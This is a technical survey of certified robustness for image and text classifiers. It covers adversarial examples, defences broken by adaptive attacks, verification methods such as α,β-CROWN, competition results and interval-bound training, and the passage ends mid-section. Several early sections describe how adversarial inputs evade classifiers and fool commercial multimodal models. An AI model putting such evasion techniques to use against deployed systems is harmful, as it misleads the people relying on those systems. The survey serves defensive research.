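# Certified robustness of neural networks in vision and language: the existing guarantees, method by method

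## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to one particular input, within a stated limit, can alter a particular neural network's answer. For an image classifier, the limit might be that no pixel becomes more than 1% brighter or darker; for a text classifier, it might be that at most two words change. The proof covers every input within the limit, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. Researchers turned to proofs because small, deliberate changes easily fool neural networks, and because most defences that had passed tests against such changes later failed.

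### Adversarial examples and broken defences

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) considers an attacker who has a sample that a trained classifier flags as malicious. The attacker looks for the change, within some maximum distance, that lowers the "malicious" score the most. The attack uses gradient descent, which follows the slope of the score downhill in small steps. The main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that used keyword counts. Removing keywords can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add them, and 5 to 10 additions almost always got a file past a linear classifier. An attacker who had no access to the detector's internals and trained a substitute classifier on 100 files did only slightly worse.

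Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image networks and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input with such a change. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, and many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on other data. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero.

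Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter because an image has so many pixels. Networks compute weighted sums of their inputs. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where the weight is negative, the sum moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. A digit image of 28 × 28 pixels has n = 784, so with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.1 the sum moves by 7.84, although each pixel moves by only 0.1. Random noise does not line up with the weights, so its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

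Few of the many defences that followed lasted. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine from a single machine learning conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven seemed strong because they hid the gradient that attacks follow, for instance by sending the image through a cleaning step with no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. With this and similar techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One defence that held up was adversarial training, in which the network trains on new adversarial examples generated throughout training.

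Designers then began to test their defences against attacks built specifically to beat them. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way. Four years later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reported very little robustness in another defence. Large models are still vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used techniques about a decade old to fool commercial models that read both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

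Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work. A defender can show this with a proof, but not with a list of failed attacks.

### Margins, norms and radii

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, which for an image are the brightness values of its pixels, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the highest score of any other class. Most of the networks covered here alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

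A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to show what a certificate has to prove. Let its margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 2.1

where m compares the class predicted at the point (0.5, 0) with the other class. At that point both ReLU terms equal 0.5 and cancel, so the margin is 2.1. The class holds as long as m stays positive. At (0.5, −0.5) the first term is 0 and the second is 1, which gives a margin of 1.1 and the same answer. At (1.2, −1.2) the terms are 0 and 2.4, the margin is −0.3, and the other class wins. The point (1.2, −1.2) is therefore an adversarial example for (0.5, 0). Is there a nearer one? Trying more points might turn one up, but it could never show that there is none.

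"Nearer" depends on how one measures the change, which here is (0.7, −1.2). Three measures, or norms, are in common use:

| Norm | What it measures | Value for the change (0.7, −1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any single entry | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 | the Euclidean length of the whole change | about 1.39 |
| ℓ0 | the number of entries changed | 2 |

The ℓ∞ norm suits faint changes spread over a whole image, and the ℓ0 norm suits an attacker who alters a few pixels by any amount. All inputs within a distance ε of the original form a norm ball. When the input has two coordinates, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The set of changed inputs that a certificate covers is called its perturbation set, and it need not be a norm ball.

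Figures under different norms cannot be compared directly. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. A common ℓ∞ limit on changes to these images is 8/255, or about eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. If every number changes by that much, the total change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than twelve times the 36/255 limit at which many papers report ℓ2 results.

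*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), formulates certification as a minimisation problem. For each rival class, the task is to find the minimum of the original class's score minus the rival's over the perturbation set. If this minimum is positive for every rival, no allowed change can alter the answer. A method does not need to compute the minimum exactly, because a positive lower bound for every rival is enough. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method can complete this proof. It cannot exceed the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and it is usually smaller because the bounds are loose.

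### Certified accuracy

Researchers evaluate a whole network on a set of labeled test inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the method also proves that the answer stays the same throughout that radius. Accuracy under attack, or empirical robustness, is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack alters the inputs within the same radius.

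What one would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are correct and that no allowed change can upset. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, give the relation between the three:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because a proof may fail on an input that is in fact robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. For example, a network might classify 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. If an attack flips 250 of those and a verifier certifies 400, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, and it is unknown whether the network is robust on the 150 images that were neither flipped nor certified. The two bounds can be combined only if they use the same norm and radius, which is not always the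 case in published tables.

Clean accuracy is a cruder upper limit on robust accuracy, since an attacker may leave the input unchanged. One CIFAR-10 network that Chiron and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 76.93% and a certified accuracy of 63.06% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so its true robust accuracy at that radius lies between the two. Another network in their comparison, trained to be more accurate and less tightly constrained, reached 88.55% clean accuracy and 0.77% certified accuracy. That range is too wide to tell whether the network is fragile or the proof technique is too weak for it.

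Being easy to certify is different from being robust. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), adversarially trained networks resist attacks well, but verifiers cannot certify them in a reasonable time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) gives the opposite example of a linear classifier. It is trivial to certify because a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but if its margins are small, the certificates cover only tiny perturbations. Much of the work on certificates therefore goes into training networks that are easier to prove things about, and a low certified accuracy is weak evidence that a network is easy to attack.

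### Kinds of guarantee

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation set, and tries to determine whether any perturbation in the set can change the network's answer. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. For the small network above at (0.5, 0), with an ℓ∞ limit of 1.2, a complete verifier must return a counterexample such as (1.2, −1.2). An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" here, and also for a smaller limit within which the network is robust.

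A certificate requires a sound verifier. Completeness is harder to achieve, because exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that designers of methods for larger networks commonly give up completeness to keep soundness and speed. They also note that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, and that only a few of the 39 works in their survey took rounding into account. In rare cases, rounding can make a verifier that has been proved sound give a wrong result.

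Guarantees can also be either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic verifier never certifies a non-robust input. Li and colleagues define a probabilistic verifier as one for which this holds only with a probability fixed in advance, such as 99.9%. The main source of probabilistic certificates is randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over many noisy copies of it and has to estimate the vote from a sample.

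The 99.9% refers to the reliability of the verifier's random sampling, not to the share of allowed changes that are harmless. An unlucky sample can make the vote look more lopsided than it is, so that the verifier issues a certificate it should have withheld. Across 1,000 non-robust inputs, it would wrongly certify at most one on average. When the sample is not unlucky, the certificate covers every change in the perturbation set, as a deterministic one does.

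### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate shows only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct answers, but that requires labels, which a system in use doesn't have for the inputs it receives.

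Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They note that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but the input being certified may itself be the product of an attack, in which case that different answer could be the right one. In their extreme example, a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input is certified everywhere but useless. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples.

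The objection is much weaker when the defender knows how far the attacker can move an image. If the received image has a certified radius of r and the attacker moved it by no more than r, the original image lies within that radius and would have received the same answer, so the attack did not change the answer. A certified adversarial example must therefore have come from a change larger than its certified radius. In practice, though, an attacker can make a larger change or a different kind of change, such as a slight rotation, which alters many pixels and puts the image far from the original in any of the norms above.

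### Why text needs other perturbation sets

Pixel values vary almost continuously, and an image looks the same after a tiny change to each one. Words are discrete, and even a one-word edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "the film was good" becomes "the film was not good". A certificate that covered every one-word insertion would prove that a classifier of film reviews keeps its answer even when the answer should change. Choosing a perturbation set for text therefore requires judging which edits preserve meaning.

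In 2013, Biggio and colleagues proposed limiting the number of words an attacker may manipulate in a spam message, so that the message keeps its meaning. For PDF files, they allowed the attacker only to increase keyword counts. Work on text classifiers has since defined the set of allowed changes in two main ways. Some papers list the permitted replacements for each word, usually near-synonyms. Others allow any text within a certain edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The ℓ0 norm counts changed positions, which works for substitutions but not for insertions, because a single inserted word shifts every word after it.

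Sets of this kind are finite, so in principle one could check every member. If a 50-word review has five permitted replacements per word and at most one word may change, there are 250 altered texts, and running the classifier on all of them is a sound and complete verification. Allowing two replacements adds 30,625 texts. Allowing every word to change gives 6 to the power of 50 possible texts, or about 8 × 10^38, which is too many to check one by one.

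## Checking a finished network with linear bounds and case splitting

A norm ball around an image contains infinitely many inputs, so no verifier can run the network on each one. But a ReLU is either active and passes its input through, or inactive and outputs zero. Fixing the state of every ReLU reduces the network to a linear formula, whose minimum over the ball is easy to compute. Exact verifiers work through the possible combinations of states. α,β-CROWN, maintained by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines this case splitting with fast approximate bounds that let it skip most combinations. It works on trained networks without changing them.

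### Exact checking and what it costs

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the direct approach, which is to fix each ReLU as active or inactive, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for every combination. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most case splits. It looks for an input in the allowed region that produces a forbidden output. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the link between them. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, then finds values that satisfy the remaining constraints. Reluplex picks a ReLU whose two values do not match, corrects one of them, and repairs any constraints this breaks. It splits a ReLU into its two cases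 only if such repairs fail to make the values match.

The small network from the previous section gives an example of a mismatch. Its margin is m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 2.1, where the first ReLU is the sum neuron and the second is the difference neuron. In a search for a point with margin 0, the simplex method might return (0.5, 0) with an output of 0 for the sum neuron and 2.1 for the difference neuron. The linear formula then gives 0 as required, but both neurons actually output 0.5 at that point, so Reluplex has to adjust the values.

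Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Among other things, they proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It describes a ReLU with input z and output y by linear inequalities and one extra variable a, which must be either 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the inequalities are

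y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. General-purpose solvers can search over the values of all the switches. According to Li and colleagues, this works on medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained to be certifiable, but networks with ordinary or adversarial training are hard to check this way, even on handwritten digits.

Exact checking is NP-complete because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether a set of clauses can all hold at once. Each clause requires at least one of three statements to be true. If a, b and c stand for a clause's three statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of these neurons over all clauses is 0 exactly when every clause holds, and further neurons can rule out inputs between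 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, which no known algorithm does.

Approximating the answer is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius within any constant factor of the exact one. These results concern the worst case, but particular networks can be much easier to verify.

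### Interval arithmetic

The method that bounds a network with the least computation calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. For the lower limit of a weighted sum, each positive weight multiplies the lower limit of its input, and each negative weight multiplies the upper limit. For the upper limit, the two are swapped. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

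Take the example network in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0.5, 0). Here x1 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and x2 between −1 and 1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 therefore lie between −1.5 and 2.5, and both ReLU outputs between 0 and 2.5. The smallest margin these limits allow is

0 − 2.5 + 2.1 = −0.4

The bound is negative, so interval arithmetic cannot certify the point at this radius, but no input in the ball has this margin. The difference neuron outputs 2.5 only at (1.5, −1), and there the sum neuron outputs 0.5, not 0. Interval arithmetic combines the worst case of each neuron even when no single input produces both worst cases. At radius r the bound is 1.6 − 2r, so the method certifies every radius below 0.8.

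In a deep network this slack grows from layer to layer. Li and colleagues note that interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, but its bounds are usually too loose to be useful on a normally trained network. Networks trained on the interval bounds themselves are an exception, as the next section explains.

### Linear bounds and the choice of slope

With linear bounds, the verifier keeps linear formulas that show how each neuron depends on the input, instead of the two numbers per neuron that interval arithmetic keeps. Weighted sums need no approximation, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is itself linear. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the ball is called stable, and it needs no approximation either, because it always outputs zero or always copies its input. Only an undecided ReLU, whose input can take either sign, needs an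 approximation.

The graph of an undecided ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Letting the switch a in the mixed-integer description take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. With a triangle for each undecided ReLU, verification becomes a linear program, which a standard solver can handle. This is still slow, and Li and colleagues put the time at several hours to several days for one input to a typical CIFAR-10 network.

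CROWN, the method from which the verifier takes half its name, avoids the solver. It keeps the upper side of the triangle and replaces the two lower sides with a single line y ≥ αz, where α is a slope between 0 and 1. It then works backward from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result can only be lower than the true margin.
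3. Insert the weighted sums that feed these ReLUs, which gives a formula in the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the input x is left, so that m(x) ≥ c·x + d for some coefficients c and a constant d.

The minimum of this formula over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0 is c·x0 + d − ε(|c1| + … + |cn|). The triangles require limits l and u for every hidden neuron, which the verifier finds by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. This method is more precise than interval bounds but slower. Li and colleagues estimate that its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, compared with the square for intervals.

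Both neurons of the example have the limits −1.5 and 2.5, so the upper line is y ≤ 0.625z + 0.9375. The sum neuron has a positive weight and gets the lower line, and the difference neuron has a negative weight and gets the upper one:

m(x) ≥ α(x1 + x2) − 0.625(x1 − x2) − 0.9375 + 2.1

= (α − 0.625)x1 + (α + 0.625)x2 + 1.1625

The bound depends heavily on the slope α. With α = 0 the minimum over the ball is −0.4, no better than interval arithmetic, and with α = 1 it is −0.65, which is worse. A common rule of thumb sets the slope to 1 when u > |l|, which here would give the bound of −0.65. With α = 0.625 the x1 terms cancel and leave 1.25x2 + 1.1625, whose minimum is −0.0875.

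α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, changing them in small steps that raise the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the verifier unsound. In deep networks it also tunes the slopes that determine the limits of hidden neurons. With the best slope at each radius, the example network is certifiable up to about 0.958.

### The barrier for one neuron at a time

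No choice of lines would certify the example at radius 1. At the point (1, −1), the triangles allow outputs of 0 for the sum neuron and 2.1875 for the difference neuron, which gives a margin of −0.0875. The difference neuron's true output there is 2, and the true margin is 0.1. No lines can exclude the false value 2.1875, because any convex region that contains the whole graph of the ReLU also contains the triangle.

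Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that methods that approximate each ReLU separately by linear bounds cannot give tighter bounds than the linear program built from the triangles, given the same limits for the hidden neurons. Li and colleagues report that this linear program usually certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact verification does.

One way past the barrier is to constrain several neurons together. In the example, the inputs of the two neurons differ by 2x₂, which is at most 2 in size, and a ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers. The output of the difference neuron therefore exceeds that of the sum neuron by at most 2, so the margin is at least 2.1 − 2 = 0.1. No description of either neuron alone implies this bound on the difference between their outputs. The bound is an example of a cutting plane, an inequality that holds for every state the network can reach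 but excludes impossible states that the approximation allows.

Finding useful cutting planes is harder in a large network because describing several inputs jointly and in full can require exponentially many inequalities. GCP-CROWN, one component of α,β-CROWN, takes cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver and adds them to the backward calculation. A newer component, BICCOS, infers cutting planes from the results of case splitting.

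### Branch and bound

Splitting cases also gets past the barrier, because an undecided ReLU becomes linear once its case is fixed. Suppose the verifier splits the difference neuron. If the neuron is inactive, its output is 0 and the margin is at least 2.1. If it is active, its output is exactly x1 − x2, and with slope 1 for the sum neuron

m(x) ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 2.1 = 2x2 + 2.1 ≥ 0.1

Both cases have a positive bound, so the point is certified at radius 1. The bound is exact, since the margin at (1, −1) is 0.1. The same split certifies the point at every radius below 1.05. Adversarial examples appear just beyond that radius. For instance, the margin at (1.06, −1.06) is −0.02.

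| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 1 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Linear bounds with the best slope | −0.0875 | about 0.958 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.1 (exact) | 1.05 |

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the property is proved, and if an attack finds a counterexample, the property is false. Otherwise the verifier splits an undecided ReLU, bounds each half, and continues with the halves that are still open. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed, the problem there is linear and can be solved exactly, so the procedure is complete. The worst case is still 2^n branches, but a positive bound on a branch with 20 undecided ReLUs settles about a million combinations at once.

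Each split adds a condition, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 for an inactive sum neuron. CROWN's backward calculation has no place for it, since it minimises over the whole ball, including points outside the branch. β-CROWN fixes this with a multiplier. Suppose the verifier splits the sum neuron instead and keeps the old limits for the difference neuron. In the inactive branch the formula is

m(x) ≥ −0.625(x1 − x2) + 1.1625

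Its minimum over the ball is −0.4, at (1.5, −1), which lies outside this branch. Adding β(x1 + x2) to the formula, with β ≥ 0, can give a tighter bound. Inside the branch, x1 + x2 is never positive, so the added term never raises the formula, and the new minimum over the whole ball is still a valid lower bound for the branch. With β = 0.625, the bound rises from −0.4 to −0.0875. α,β-CROWN tunes these multipliers together with the slopes and processes many branches at once on a graphics processor.

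The bound on the active branch of the sum neuron is also only −0.0875, so splitting this neuron does not improve on the unsplit bound, whereas splitting the difference neuron completes the proof. The choice of which neuron to split next can greatly affect the running time, and researchers have tried both hand-written and learned rules for making it. For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input region instead of the neurons. α,β-CROWN can also pass small networks to a mixed-integer solver, and an extension called GenBaB splits functions other than ReLU.

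### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, has tested these tools since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, received 0 for no answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool that guessed would therefore need to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points overall. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

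α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 instances, 1,982 of them with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample, and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, 3,108 solved instances and no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, using many of the same techniques. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 1,813.6 points. It relies mainly on zonotopes, geometric shapes that, like linear bounds, record how neurons depend on shared inputs.

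α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT, second in 2025, fell to fourth in 2026. It solved 89% of the text benchmark safenlp but gave 86 wrong answers there, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five image benchmarks and on safenlp.

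| Benchmark | Network size | Proved, 2026 | Counterexample, 2026 | Unsolved, 2026 | Unsolved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vggnet16 | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| tinyimagenet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 of 200 | 25 of 200 |
| cifar100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 of 200 | 71 of 200 |
| vit | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 of 200 | 75 of 200 |
| challenging_certified_training | seven-layer convolutional networks | 27 | 11 | 22 of 60 | not in the competition |
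| safenlp | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 of 1,080 | 0 of 1,080 |

The comparison between years is rough because some instances changed. On safenlp, for example, α,β-CROWN solved every instance in both years but found 647 counterexamples in 2025 and 662 in 2026. The clearest gain is on cifar100, while results on tinyimagenet and vit barely changed.

The unsolved shares are also not failure rates for ordinary images. The tinyimagenet, cifar100 and vit benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN can already certify. The networks in challenging_certified_training were trained with methods that make certification easier, but the instances are deliberately hard. The benchmark's proposer had run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% timed out overall, and more than 14% did on one network. Of the benchmark's 60 instances, 18 come from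 these timeouts.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every vggnet16 instance, on a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the vit instances, which use vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some vggnet16 instances allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most ReLUs stable, whereas the vit instances let every pixel change by 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, as discussed further in the section on word changes. The relusplitter benchmark shows the effect of undecided neurons directly, because its designers rewrite a network into an equivalent one with more undecided ReLUs, so that the same property becomes harder to prove.

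An entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks it proved 54 properties, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN, and on safenlp it proved 161, compared with 418. But on the malware benchmark malbeware it proved 120, compared with 121, so splitting was hardly needed.

Exact checking of the ACAS Xu networks has also become faster since Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. It also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, of the kind used in the NP-completeness proof.

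α,β-CROWN lost most of its missing points on vit, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. This is weak evidence that the 77 instances α,β-CROWN left open are robust. The designers of vit had removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Under the competition's rules, a false proof costs points only if another tool produces a counterexample, so a false proof on an instance that resists attack can pass as correct.

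### Rounding errors

These proofs ignore rounding, which matters most when a margin is tiny. At a radius of 1.04999999, the example network's smallest margin is 0.00000002. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use are about 0.00000024 apart near 2, so a computer evaluating the network at that radius could get a margin of zero or less even though the proof is correct. Rounding inside the verifier can also change a bound from slightly negative to slightly positive.

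Li and colleagues cite work by Zombori and colleagues and by Jia and Rinard, who found that some complete verifiers are unsound under floating-point arithmetic and that attackers can use the errors to fool them. A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound in this respect when it runs on an ordinary processor. However, the network itself may run on another machine that rounds differently.

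That problem disrupted the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored all tools twice, once accepting only exact violations and once allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. Under the exact rule, the tool NNV won the cifar100 benchmark with 190 proofs. With the tolerance, counterexamples contradicted 19 of those proofs, and NNV's score fell to zero. On soundnessbench, a benchmark with counterexamples designed to be hard to find, all 18 of CORA's proofs counted as correct under the exact rule and as wrong with the tolerance.

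The 2026 rules are a compromise. A counterexample's input must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof keep theirs. The tolerance therefore cannot cause a true property to be judged false.

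α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer in 2026 was on soundnessbench. At present, anyone who relies on a verifier's "proved" has to trust its code as well as its mathematics. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require each tool to output its proof, so that a separate program could check it.

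## Training image classifiers with interval bounds

Unlike the verifiers in the previous section, which take a network as it is, certified training changes the network to make a proof easier to find. It computes an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to a training image could cause and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. For ℓ∞ changes, the leading methods for ReLU networks compute the bound with interval arithmetic, a technique called interval bound propagation (IBP), even though intervals are about the loosest bounds available. Researchers usually compare these methods on CNN-7, a convolutional network with seven layers of weights.

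### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

De Palma trained two CNN-7 networks per benchmark, the first adversarially and the second with a certified training method. The second network also learned from the first. The table compares them on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The last column covers the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds of branch and bound per image.

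| ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained networks are more accurate on clean images and under attack, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about them. At 8/255, certified training lowers clean accuracy by 23 points. Since both networks have the same architecture, the difference must come from their weights.

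Neural networks are hard to certify partly because the intervals widen from layer to layer. If every input to a neuron can move by r, the interval for the weighted sum has a radius of r times the sum of the absolute weights. With 100 inputs and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, that factor is 10, and three such layers multiply the radius by 1,000. Most real changes move the sum far less, because positive and negative contributions cancel. But with wide intervals, many ReLUs could be either active or inactive, which loosens the linear bounds and increases the number of cases to split. Adversarial training does not narrow the intervals, because it measures the loss only at individual attacked images.

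De Palma's adversarially trained networks fit this account. All of them were trained with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, and only the one with the strongest penalty had a substantial certified accuracy, 17.4% on TinyImageNet (64 × 64 images in 200 classes). This is only suggestive, because the networks also differed in data and radius. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks and could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

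### From intervals to a loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For an image with label y and class scores z it is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y))

where the sum runs over every class i other than y. The loss is small when the correct class leads all others by a wide margin. For robustness, one would like to minimise the largest loss anywhere in the norm ball, but finding it is as hard as exact verification. An attack gives a value at or below this maximum, and adversarial training minimises that value. Interval bounds give a value at or above it.

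Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use interval arithmetic to bound each class score over the ball of allowed perturbations around an image. They then compute the cross-entropy with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. No image in the ball can have a higher loss than this. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the calculation also proves that the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

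Bounding each class score separately can use a high value of a hidden neuron for one class and a low value of the same neuron for another. Suppose two classes have the scores h and h − 1, where h is the neuron's value and lies between 0 and 2. The separate bounds give a smallest margin of 0 − 1 = −1, although the margin is always 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore bound the difference between the scores directly in the last layer, which gave a small but consistent improvement.

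The example network of the previous sections has two classes, so its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. At (0.5, 0) with radius 1 there are three different values:

| | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the unchanged input | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| At the worst input in the ball | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| From interval bounds | −0.4 | 0.91 |

Certified training changes the weights to raise the interval lower bound on the margin. If the difference neuron enters the margin with a weight of −0.8 instead of −1, the bound rises to 0 − 0.8 × 2.5 + 2.1 = 0.1. Intervals alone now certify the point, which previously took linear bounds and a split. This does no harm for a single point, but over a whole dataset, pressure towards small weights makes it harder for the network to tell similar images apart, and clean accuracy falls.

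Interval bounds take little computation, so training with them is fast. For a small network on handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with interval bounds and 8.5 with adversarial training. An earlier certified method based on linear programming took two minutes.

### Raising the radius slowly

In an untrained network the intervals are so wide that training on them at full radius is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a radius of zero, where the interval loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise it to the target. They also mix in the ordinary loss:

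L = κ × (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) × (interval loss)

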